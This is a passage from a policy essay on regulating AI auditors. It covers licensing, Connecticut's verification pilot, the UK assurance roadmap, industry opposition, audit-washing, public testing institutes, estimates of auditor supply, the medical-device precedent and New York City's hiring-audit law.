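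Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. The government's power to withdraw licences is meant to prevent this, but it works best when failures are frequent and easy to count, as crashes are. A regulator of frontier models might have a perfect record only because no catastrophe had happened yet, and withdrawing its licence after one would be too late to prevent the harm. For these risks, the government has to judge regulators' methods in advance, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

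Dean Ball, an American technology policy writer, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify frontier developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, but would lose this protection if they behaved recklessly or deceitfully.

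Ball's reward is much larger than the one in SB 813. If a criminal used Halden's model in a cyberattack, certification could block the victims' claims against Halden altogether, whereas under SB 813 a court would only take the audit into account. A large reward should attract more developers, but it also makes a bad certificate more harmful, because people could lose their right to compensation from a developer that had not earned the protection.

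Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, promotes a voluntary model that falls between these two. It wants the state to set safety goals and independent organisations to work out how to test for them. Companies that pass could use the result as evidence in court. Hadfield has praised this approach, although it lets companies opt out and her original proposal with Clark did not. Fathom (2026) also welcomed the compulsory version in the FRONTIER Act, so its support does not depend on participation being voluntary.

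### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's legislature passed the first American pilot of this model in May 2026. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) allows the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five independent verification organisations. The pilot runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. It replaces a similar pilot in a bill passed earlier in the session, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026).

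The act leaves much of the standard-setting to applicants, although Fathom says that the state sets the standards. Each applicant must identify the harms it wants to prevent, define an acceptable level of risk, and propose measurements and targets. Larkfield might apply to verify that chatbots give dangerous medical advice in fewer than one in 100,000 health conversations. It would have to explain where that target came from and how it would keep measuring the rate. The department would then decide whether to approve the application.

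This lets the state compare several approaches without writing its own standards first. But two organisations could set different limits for the same risk, and a company could choose the one with the looser limit. The department would need enough expertise to notice this, and the act requires it to run the pilot with existing funds.

A verified company can use its status as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only if the verification covered that kind of harm. It cannot use the evidence against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. Verification would probably not help the hiring tool's vendor if the nurse sued for discrimination, since such a claim is usually not for personal injury or property damage.

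The department can suspend or remove a verifier whose process is ineffective or misleading. It can also act if a verified model causes a harm that the programme was meant to prevent and this reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. This is fairer than punishing Larkfield for every accident, since even a good test will miss some failures. The section that creates the pilot does not provide a separate appeal.

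The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. That should be long enough to learn whether companies volunteer and what verification involves, but it is probably too short to tell whether the pilot prevents rare harms. Virginia is moving more cautiously. Fathom reports that its governor signed legislation in 2026 asking a state commission to study the idea.

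### The UK's assurance roadmap

The British government is trying to build the profession without a compulsory register or a general requirement for audits. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses "assurance" to include audits, tests and other ways of checking AI systems. The government planned to bring together professional bodies, standards organisations and others to write a voluntary code of ethics. They would then define the skills that each kind of assurance work requires and the information that assessors need from companies. Certification or registration of individual professionals could follow.

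The roadmap also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, which are needed because even a licensed auditor may have no reliable test for some dangers. Partnership on AI similarly asks policymakers to prioritise professional standards and a shared skills framework, and asks funders to support non-profit assessors.

For Larkfield, the British approach would create few immediate costs. Its engineers could find out which audit skills they lacked, and its security auditors how much they needed to learn about models. But a careless competitor could ignore the voluntary code and charge less. The government would be relying on customers to care whether a firm followed the code, at least until it introduced something stronger.

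### What audit firms want

Several audit firms have asked governments to regulate them. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, which audits technology companies, wants rules for the auditors hired under the White House Accord. He argues that a credible market protects the public and stops careless auditors from undercutting careful ones (*I audit tech companies for a living*, Federal News Network, 2026). Desai of Schellman calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of auditors' work. The AI audit firm BABL AI supported an early draft of AB 1405 (Werner, *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*, 2025).

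All three firms have a commercial interest in these rules, which can create demand for audits and keep out cheaper competitors. An established firm can also afford the paperwork more easily than a new one. The qualifications they propose therefore deserve close scrutiny, though the firms may be right, since they see bad audits more often than most people do. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and traditional auditors each bring something useful, and that neither background automatically qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system.

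The industry has also begun to create its own credentials. Desai describes a joint service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, the start-up with its own AI audit framework. The service combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, which assessors repeat every three months. A regulator could adopt the useful parts of such schemes, but should be wary of making one company's product a requirement for a licence. A licence that required long experience in accounting would exclude most of Larkfield's engineers, who may be the only people at the firm able to tell whether Halden's safeguards work.

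## The case against a private audit duty

Some critics would oppose mandatory private audits even if every auditor were licensed. They would rather have companies assess their own risks, or leave the checking to insurers or the government. Other critics accept that audits may eventually be worth requiring, but only after the field has agreed on standards. Better training and standards would satisfy only this second group.

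### Missing standards and conflicting rules

Trade associations have made the most detailed case for waiting, especially the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the technology group TechNet and the Business Software Alliance (BSA). In a letter opposing AB 1405, the bill to register auditors, BSA (2025) said that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework governing auditors' conduct, and enough resources to do the work. It saw no guarantee that these would exist by 2027, when the bill, as then written, would have taken effect.

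Suppose California had required the hiring tool's vendor to have an audit that year. One auditor might compare men's and women's scores and pass the tool. Another might follow whole applications through the software, find that it drops everything after the second page, and fail it. Both could claim to have followed good practice, because there would be no agreed standard for which tests to run. The vendor would prefer the first auditor, and the hospital group would not know that the audit had missed the fault.

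Such audits could do harm beyond wasting fees. According to a summary by the Senate Committee on Appropriations (2025), CalChamber and its allies warned that inconsistent audits could damage trust in AI and in auditing. If the first few hundred audits are poor, careful auditors may later struggle to persuade anyone that theirs are different.

The California Board of Accountancy, which regulates accountants, shared industry's worry about consistency. It told the committee that AB 1405 would probably lead to inconsistencies in who could perform audits and how, and to large differences in cost. The final law partly addresses this by letting accountants follow their own profession's standards, but other auditors will still choose which standards to apply, at least until the state sets some. The register also costs money, which the state agency in charge estimated at $5 million to $10 million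 a year for the 2025 version.

TechNet objected mainly to conflicting state rules. In a passage quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, TechNet pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned of "best practices" that might be technically incompatible. For example, one state might require Halden to measure how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice per conversation, and another per user. Halden would have to run and document two sets of tests for the same danger, without making anyone safer.

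Opposition continued after California decided to keep audits voluntary. In August 2026, BSA (2026) said that AB 1405 and SB 813, the bill to designate expert auditors, "put the cart before the horse". In a letter 11 days later, BSA (2026) objected that SB 813 did not require applicants to have minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. State approval might still impress customers and courts. BSA also expected companies to buy audits defensively because, under the bill, courts would have to treat an audit as relevant evidence.

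These concerns are reasonable, but professions have often developed their standards after the work became compulsory. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 German Marshall Fund policy paper by Goodman and Tréhu, describes how this happened in finance. England first required financial audits in the mid-19th century, when auditors had no organised profession, uniform standards or established training. American accountants began to organise around 1900, and Congress required public companies to have audited accounts in the 1930s. Farley and Lansang (2025) also draw on financial auditing to argue that governments should require AI audits, carried out by professionals under public oversight.

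This history also partly supports the critics. About 80 years passed between the first English requirement and the American laws, and Congress still had to strengthen oversight after Enron. AI auditors can borrow a lot from accountants and should not need as long, but their early audits may be as uneven as the trade associations fear.

BSA's position is also partly circular. It opposed compulsory audits in 2025 partly because no framework governed auditors, then opposed a framework in 2026 partly because California had no general audit requirement. Lawmakers who accepted both arguments could not enact either one first. As a way forward, BSA suggests letting international bodies write the standards, and it notes that a joint ISO and IEC committee has already published more than 20 on AI. The 2025 standard for certifiers suggests that this approach can work, at least for audits of how a company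 is run.

The complaint about conflicting state rules is a reason to prefer a national duty. BSA itself said in 2025 that a single national law would be the most effective approach. OpenAI, a BSA member, disagreed with the group about California. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements.

Some of the opposition would probably continue even if auditors had mature standards. CalChamber (2025) opposed AB 1018, the bill on automated decisions about people, objecting that it targeted businesses of all sizes and regulated even lower-risk systems. Better auditing standards would not address that complaint. BSA objects to any private audit duty, whenever it starts, and prefers to require impact assessments, in which a company documents the risks of its own system and how it will reduce them.

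Impact assessments should usually cost less than an outside audit, and the people who do them already know the system. But nobody outside the company has to check them. The German Marshall Fund paper describes how Facebook's parent company, Meta, assessed its own role in the genocide in Myanmar, in a review that critics dismissed as "ethics washing". Impact assessments may well be a useful starting point for an auditor, but they do not provide the outside check that led people to ask for audits.

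### Audits that reassure without protecting anyone

An audit can mislead people even when a competent auditor follows a settled standard. The vendor might earn a clean report for its record-keeping while its tool still mishandles long applications. The hospital group might have checked the tool itself without the report, but now it has less reason to check and a document to show anyone who complains. In that case, the nurse would be worse off than if there had been no audit.

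Goodman and Tréhu call this "audit-washing", by analogy with "greenwashing", in which companies use superficial measures to appear environmentally friendly. They give examples of several ways it can happen.

A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, required Google to obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme. One assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts ruled against Google in the same period in cases suggesting it had broken federal wiretapping law. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals. The yearly audits in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act have the same weakness.

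HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned how independent the auditors were and how much they had examined. HireVue required anyone who wanted to read the result on its website to sign a nondisclosure agreement first, which made it hard to compare the advertisement with the audit.

Facebook's civil rights audit had a different problem, which was that nobody could make the company act on it. In 2020 the auditors published an 89-page report that harshly criticised the company's decisions on hate speech and election misinformation. But Facebook had not committed to following their advice, and its chief operating officer said it would not make every change they wanted.

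These cases are good evidence that an audit can fail to protect people, but weaker evidence that it leaves them worse off. Google might have treated its users' data the same way without an assessment, and it is hard to know whether regulators would have watched the company more closely. The Google and Facebook reviews also dealt with privacy and civil rights in general, rather than a particular AI system.

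Davis and colleagues provide more direct evidence about AI, though from published documents rather than commercial audits. They reviewed 58 documents, mostly proposals, on whole-system audits. Only 26 used the word "auditor", usually without explaining the auditor's position or qualifications. Nearly three-quarters of the documents took an internal approach, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

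The documents also differed in what they set out to measure. Davis and colleagues counted 33 qualities, from accuracy to trust, and more than 28 audit approaches. They criticise a 2025 study by DeGrave and colleagues for claiming to audit systems that detect skin cancer while measuring only the models. A clinic that relied on such a result might wrongly assume that someone had also tested the software on the clinic's own photographs. Davis and colleagues conclude that the audits they reviewed are closer to evaluations than to formal audits.

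The review shows that, by late 2024, researchers had little agreement on what an audit of a whole AI system should involve. A law that simply required "an audit" could therefore give companies credit for very different things. However, a young research field tends to produce many proposals, and academic databases may miss work that audit firms do for clients, so the review cannot show how often a paid auditor approves a harmful system.

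Requiring auditors to disclose what they did not examine would help. When Wilson and colleagues audited the hiring company Pymetrics in 2021, they covered one product and stressed the importance of "understanding what we were not auditing". If the vendor's auditor wrote that it had not tested how the tool extracts text from files, the hospital group could run that test itself with a few long applications.

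But the hospital group has to see the report first, and California's AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The vendor could advertise the pass and withhold the list of gaps. Disclosure would not have solved Facebook's problem, because the public could already read what the auditors had found. When publishing the findings does not solve the problem, a regulator needs the power to order changes.

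Delaying an audit duty would not prevent false assurance, because even experienced auditors can approve good records and miss a bad system. The risk of false assurance is an objection to any duty with narrow criteria, secret reports or no consequences, but it does not rule out a better one. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* supports this distinction. It describes current approaches as potentially "actively harmful" and warns that internal auditing easily becomes "safety-washing", but prefers external audits if they have credible standards.

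### Government testing as an alternative

An auditor who tests whether Halden's model can help someone build a biological weapon may end up with instructions for building one. The auditor may also need access to Halden's trade secrets and, under most proposals, would depend on Halden for its fee. Government testers can have security clearances and do not depend on Halden for future work. A legislature could also give them the right to enter Halden's offices and examine its models. If these advantages matter enough, private firms are the wrong choice for the most dangerous tests, however well trained they are.

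*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU. It divided each audit into three tasks: developing the method, collecting evidence and judging it. Public bodies tended to do more of this work when the risks were severe or uncertain, when claims were expensive to verify, and when auditors needed sensitive information. They were also more involved in industries with a few dominant companies.

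Aviation regulators take a large part in collecting evidence, judging it and overseeing auditors. For the security of radio devices, which are more numerous and less dangerous, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government oversees the auditors.

Stein and colleagues recommend dividing audits of advanced AI between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies would be directly involved in tests of critical risks that require access to a model's internal workings or to sensitive information. Private firms could audit a developer's governance and security under public oversight, and run standard tests that only involve questioning the model and checking its answers. For example, government officials might test whether Halden's model would help with weapons, while Larkfield checked whether Halden followed its own release procedure.

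This division is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Stein and colleagues describe who audits in each industry but do not measure whether the audits work. They studied only nine cases and used rough measures, such as the number of news search results as a measure of public concern. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft also crashed despite the large public role in aviation auditing, so such a role does not guarantee a thorough check.

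Government testing would also need many more people. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of audit staff. They scaled the number of public staff in other regimes to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. Scaling from medical devices gave 100 to 200 people, and scaling from aviation gave 600 to 900. They call this a simplistic first estimate, partly because an industry's size may not match its need for audits.

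Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, is one of the best-known public testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. It has also recruited leading technical staff despite paying less than private companies, which is encouraging because low pay is a common reason to doubt that governments can do such work.

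But as of mid-November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had no legal power to make companies hand over their models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would let the institute test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. A tester that relies on companies' goodwill has some reason not to offend them, much like a private auditor that wants to keep a client.

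Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the British government added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Parliament would have to pass the clause, and a foreign developer might still resist. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims as separate gaps in British policy, so access for government testers may not be enough on its own.

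The American equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. It assesses models and works with companies on tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one such test, from Scale AI, that should help government agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry.

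CAISSI has also relied on developers' cooperation for access to their models. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law, under its earlier name, and authorise its funding. That would make the centre more secure, but a right to demand models would need its own provision.

In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISSI as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A private auditor may want to please its client, but a government tester can face pressure from politicians who want a national company to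 succeed or a critic to suffer. If the tester does not publish its work, outsiders will struggle to tell whether this has happened.

More staff and legal powers could make public testing much stronger, but neither institute could realistically examine every hiring tool as well. Stein and colleagues leave product audits out of their proposal. So they argue against relying solely on private firms for the most dangerous model tests, now or later, but leave plenty of work for private auditors.

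Governments could also appoint private auditors themselves, which Stein and colleagues consider suitable even for critical tests. An agency could keep a pool of approved specialists and assign Larkfield's engineers to Halden, with security clearances where necessary. The government would not have to hire all the expertise it needs, and Halden could not choose its own auditor. The agency would still need enough technical staff to judge whether Larkfield had done the work properly.

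## Whether there are enough auditors

Competent AI auditors are scarce, and how much this matters depends on what the law requires them to audit. There may already be nearly enough people to audit the ten largest AI developers, but there are almost certainly too few to examine every tool that scores job applicants.

### How many auditors a law would need

A rough estimate takes one line of arithmetic:

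auditors needed = systems in scope × audits per year × hours per audit ÷ working hours per auditor

The table applies it to two invented laws. The broad one covers 10,000 products like the hiring tool, and the narrow one covers ten frontier developers.

| | Broad law | Frontier law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems or developers in scope | 10,000 | 10 |
| Audits per year | 1 | 2 |
| Hours per audit | 400 | 4,000 |
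| Total hours per year | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |
| Auditors needed, at 1,500 hours each | 2,667 | 53 |

Each frontier audit takes ten times as long, but the broad law still needs about 50 times as many auditors.

The frontier figures have some support. The FRONTIER Act would require a report on each of the very largest developers at least every six months, which matches the figure of two audits a year. We can check the number of hours against the budget of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier audits. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI wants $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $464,000 per person per year, or $310 per working hour.

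At that rate, the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a moderately thorough audit would pay for about 3,200 hours of work. The $300,000 they estimate for the cheapest audit would pay for fewer than 1,000. An audit firm might get more hours for the same money, because AVERI does no audits and its budget covers more than salaries. If ten developers each bought the cheapest audit once a year, they would need six or seven auditors in total. If each spent $5 million a year on nearly continuous scrutiny, they would need about 110.

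The inputs for the broad law are much less certain, starting with the number of systems. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, found no complete overview even of which regulated products fall into the EU's high-risk class (*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, 2026). They mapped the product types themselves, but their map doesn't show how many systems there are. For a sense of scale, assessors had 13,619 clients under the EU's main medical device law at the end of 2025, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). A law that covered AI in hiring, housing, education and healthcare could easily apply to 10,000 systems.

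The 400 hours is a guess, and it depends on what the law requires. If an audit were only a standard bias calculation that took 20 hours, the broad law would require 133 auditors.

Doubling the number of systems, the frequency of audits or the hours per audit doubles the number of auditors needed, so the input that could vary most matters most. The number of systems could range from ten to more than 10,000, a factor of at least 1,000, and the hours per audit could range from 20 to 4,000, a factor of 200. Working hours per auditor hardly vary. Lawmakers therefore affect the need for auditors mainly by choosing whom to cover, and then by deciding how deep an audit to require. The EU kept its need low by letting providers assess themselves in seven of the eight sensitive areas.

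### Why frequent updates multiply the work

The calculation assumes that an audit stays valid until the next one, but AI audits often don't. Suppose Halden, the imaginary chatbot developer, makes eight important updates a year. Repeating a 4,000-hour audit after each one would take 32,000 hours, or the full-time work of 21 auditors.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a combination that would take fewer hours. Auditors would periodically assess in depth what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a shorter review, and software would continuously monitor what changes fastest. If Halden had one full audit and seven 500-hour reviews, the total would fall to 7,500 hours, or five auditors. But somebody has to decide which updates are important, and Halden would have a reason to call most of them minor.

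Updates also affect every product built on the model. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 systems covered by the broad law use Halden's model, and each needs a 60-hour check after an update. One update would create 120,000 hours of work, enough to occupy 80 auditors for a year. If the vendors needed results within a month, the work would require 960 auditors, because each works only about 125 hours a month. Vendors could stay on the old version while they waited, but only as long as Halden kept it available.

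### Who is available now

Britain has some of the best figures on supply. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the British technology department, estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance in the UK and employed 12,572 people. If all those people were auditors, they could do more than four times the work that the broad law would require.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives a figure of 524 AI assurance firms in its foreword, but most of them are probably not auditors. They include 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 33 companies that mainly use AI themselves and only 84 assurance specialists. Their services include consulting, training and software as well as audits. The count also depends heavily on the definition. The roadmap later refers to 161 "UK-based assurance firms", and it describes third-party providers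 as a relatively small part of the market.

Most of the 84 specialists are small or medium-sized. If each had 20 people capable of auditing, which is probably generous, they could supply 1,680 auditors by giving up all their other work. That is 63% of the number the broad law would require.

The supply of auditors can grow, though. An earlier government study, in 2023, found only 17 specialist firms. DSIT also concluded that demand was below its potential. A legal duty to be audited would bring customers, but new auditors would still need training. The UK government found that firms mostly train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive or not practical enough. techUK, a trade association, says people who work on responsible AI have unclear roles and lack career paths and a standard training framework.

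International accreditation is a stricter test, but the lists of accredited certifiers show how many organisations there are, not how many auditors. BSI (2026), the British standards company, announced in March that it had become the first certifier accredited by American, British and Dutch bodies to certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. Adding up the three bodies' lists would count BSI three times, and none of the accreditations shows how many audits it can complete. When it published the standard for such certifiers, BSI (2025) referred to a "shortage of qualified auditors" and warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI sells both standards and certification, so it has a commercial interest in giving that warning, but the British government reports similar recruitment difficulties.

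The EU's pool of designated AI assessors is only beginning to form. Team-NB, the European association of medical-device notified bodies, said in May 2026 that designation under the AI Act might not start until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate assessors and assess products before the rules for medical devices apply in August 2028. Taylor (2025) reports in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB had already warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the Act.

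The European Union's temporary permission for existing product assessors to check AI ends in late January 2028. An assessor that relied on it and was still waiting for full designation could have to stop six months before the deadline, when demand is likely to be highest. Late standards also add to demand, because face-recognition companies need an outside assessor if there are no harmonised standards or equivalent specifications. Only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that is kept up to date.

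Frontier auditing needs far fewer people, but they are harder to find. Kahn reports that few people have both the technical and governance knowledge it requires, and that AI companies often hire them away with lucrative offers. If Halden hired five of the 53 auditors in the frontier case, the world would lose almost a tenth of its frontier auditing capacity.

Governments recruit from the same small group. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff when the Commission gained the power to demand access to such models in August 2026. If they did nothing else, these staff would have time for 13 audits a year, at 4,000 hours each. It is encouraging that one public body has assembled more than half as many people as the frontier case requires. But most of the unit's staff may not be experienced auditors,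 and private audit firms would have to compete with the unit for the same specialists.

### What happened with medical devices

Medical devices are the closest precedent for a rapid expansion of private assessment. The EU replaced its device laws with stricter ones, and assessors needed a new designation to work under them. Only 18 had one by 2020, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). The number rose to 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. By early 2026 there were 53, including 52 for the main device law.

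The number of assessors is a poor measure of how much work they can do. Among Team-NB's 41 members, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each by the end of 2025, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. The median was 68. If a government designated 50 AI assessors, a handful might similarly have most of the capacity.

For several years, applications arrived much faster than certificates came out. The Austrian National Public Health Institute, which surveys the assessors for the European Commission, gives these running totals for the main device law:

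| Date | Applications | Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| February 2024 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

Subtracting certificates from applications in the table doesn't give the length of the queue, because applications include those that companies withdrew, those that assessors refused, and requests to change an existing certificate. One application can also lead to several certificates. Still, the ratio of certificates to applications rose from about one for every four in 2022 to more than one for every two by 2026. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports from Team-NB's figures that the number of certificates doubled in 2024, then grew by only 45% in 2025.

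Companies also waited a long time for certificates. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of Commission data from August 2025, reports that 60% of assessors took an average of 13 to 18 months from signed contract to certificate when they assessed both the company's quality system and the product. Another 29% took 19 to 24 months. Before that, companies spent about two months reaching an agreement with an assessor, according to Emergo by UL, a consultancy.

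The EU responded in 2023 by moving the deadline for companies with certificates under the old law from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. It also gave some manufacturers of diagnostic tests until May 2026 to apply and others until May 2027. The delays kept useful products on the market, but patients had to wait longer for the stricter checks.

A shortage of assessors explains only part of the delay. IPN reports that assessors spent, on average, 58% of the time waiting for the manufacturer. Applications were most often refused because they were incomplete. By December 2025, 48 of the 52 assessors were taking new clients, and 48 had had manufacturers ask to submit technical documents late. More assessors would not have solved these problems, so an AI law should probably give companies clear instructions on what to prepare, and perhaps earlier deadlines for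 handing over documents.

The comparison with AI holds best for the EU's own rules, since many of the same organisations will assess medical AI. AI is likely to be harder to assess in some ways. Device assessors had decades of experience under the old laws and established standards to draw on, whereas AI assessors have little of either. Language models also tend to change more often than medical devices.

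In other respects, the precedent makes a shortage of auditors look more likely than it is. The AI Act adds few outside assessments to those that product laws already require. A law on frontier AI would cover only a few companies, so even a small profession could handle the audits.

The effects of a shortage would also differ. A manufacturer normally can't sell a new device until an assessor approves it, so a shortage creates a queue. Illinois will require a yearly audit, but developers can release a model without waiting for a favourable result. A shortage there would probably make audits quicker and shallower, which would be harder for the public to notice than a queue.

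### What an audit might cost a small company

Prices for small companies are even less certain than those for frontier developers. Suppose the hiring tool's vendor, with $2 million in annual revenue, needs the 400-hour audit from the broad law. The audit would cost $60,000, or 3% of revenue, at $150 an hour, and $124,000, or 6%, at the $310 an hour implied by AVERI's budget. A 20-hour bias calculation would cost $3,000 at the lower rate, so the depth of the audit matters a great deal to small companies.

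The vendor would also have to collect documents, answer questions and fix any problems. If this took one employee 300 hours, it might cost almost as much as a cheap audit. Part of this work would be useful anyway, since a vendor that scores job applicants should already be keeping records of its tests.

Evidence from other fields suggests that some small companies would struggle with compulsory audits. The UK government cites a 2021 survey which found that certifying a cybersecurity product took six months to a year on average, and that many companies went without certification because of the cost. Companies required to have an AI audit would not have that option and would have to pay, leave the market or break the law.

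Device makers had less choice. The Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 90% of assessors' clients of known size were small or medium-sized, so small companies can often afford outside assessment when they need it to sell their products. But a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, cited by RAPS, found that more than half of EU device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the complexity of the rules. Some of the dropped products may have been poor, and others may have been useful but not profitable enough to justify the paperwork.

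### Ways to manage with fewer auditors

There are several ways to reduce the number of auditors the broad law would need. The table uses invented but plausible figures.

| Change to the broad law | Auditors needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 2,667 |
| Audit a random 10% of systems each year | 267 |
| Audit 20 underlying models once, and save 150 hours on each product | 1,720 |
| Automate 40% of the work | 1,600 |
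| Phase in the duty over five years | 533 in the first year, 2,667 in the fifth |

Sampling reduces the need for auditors the most. If a regulator picked 10% of systems at random each year, every vendor would have some reason to behave well, because any of them could be next. But a given vendor would have a 59% chance of avoiding an audit for five years, so the penalties would have to be large. If neglecting its tests saved the vendor $60,000 a year, a fine would have to exceed $600,000 to make neglect unprofitable on average, even if the audit was certain to find the problem. A company with $2 million in revenue might go bankrupt before paying it.

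Sampling can also show how common a problem is without using many auditors. Auditing a random sample of 400 systems would take 107 auditors and would show what share had a particular fault, to within about five percentage points. This might be the best first step for a government that doesn't know whether a broad duty is worth its cost. Sampling is a poor way to choose which of ten frontier developers to audit, because any of them could cause a catastrophe in a year when nobody audited it.

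Reusing audits of the underlying models avoids repeating work. In the table, auditors spend 4,000 hours on each of 20 models, and 10,000 vendors rely on the results. This saves over a third of the total hours, but auditors would still spend 250 hours per product on the vendor's own software. The vendor would also have to show that it uses the model version the auditor examined.

Automation is promising because much of an audit consists of running tests, reading records and comparing them with a list of requirements. RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments*, an account of an expert panel, reports that notified bodies already use AI in their work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, partly so they can repeat them after each update.

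The main danger is that an AI auditor may have the same weaknesses as the system it is checking. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) analyses this with a simple probability model. Suppose the vendor's tool and an AI auditor each miss 20% of the tool's faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of faults escape both. If the two run on the same language model and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 12% escape. If their mistakes are identical, 20% escape, because the auditor catches nothing that the tool missed.

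Adding more AI auditors of the same kind helps little. If the mistakes of any two auditors have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* auditors are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to just under two.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an example, but Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which the votes of nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes. Using another company's model may therefore help less than hoped. A person could repeat the most important checks, though people and AI may both miss the hardest cases. The quality of the software also matters, and the UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

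Subcontracting mainly helps with frontier audits, where a few specialists are the bottleneck. Brundage told Kahn that "dream teams" could combine people from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, AI safety non-profits and universities. If only 1,000 of the 4,000 hours in each audit required expertise in frontier models, auditing the ten developers would take 13 such specialists instead of 53, and more widely available people could do the rest. But governments counting this capacity should be careful to count each specialist only once, since three audit firms might all plan to hire Larkfield's nine engineers as subcontractors.

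Phasing in a duty gives the profession time to grow, but it does not reduce the number of auditors eventually needed. If 2,000 systems came under the broad law each year, the profession would have to add 533 auditors a year for five years. The number of device assessors more than doubled in three years, so fast growth is possible, but many of those assessors were existing organisations seeking a new designation.

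Whether there are enough auditors also depends on how a law phases in the duty to be audited. A single distant deadline lets companies wait and then apply at the same time. Team-NB expects such bottlenecks as the AI Act's deadline for medical devices approaches. Separate dates for different groups of systems would spread out the work.

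## What happened where audits became compulsory

New York City and the European Union have both required audits for several years. New York requires them of any employer that relies heavily on software to screen applicants, while the EU requires them of about two dozen of the largest online platforms and search engines. Comparing the two is the nearest thing available to a test of broad and narrow requirements, but it is imperfect because auditors do very different work in each place.

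### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The law took effect in July 2023.

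Coverage depends on how an employer uses the software. Under the city's 2023 rules, the law covers a score, ranking or recommendation if the employer:

- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

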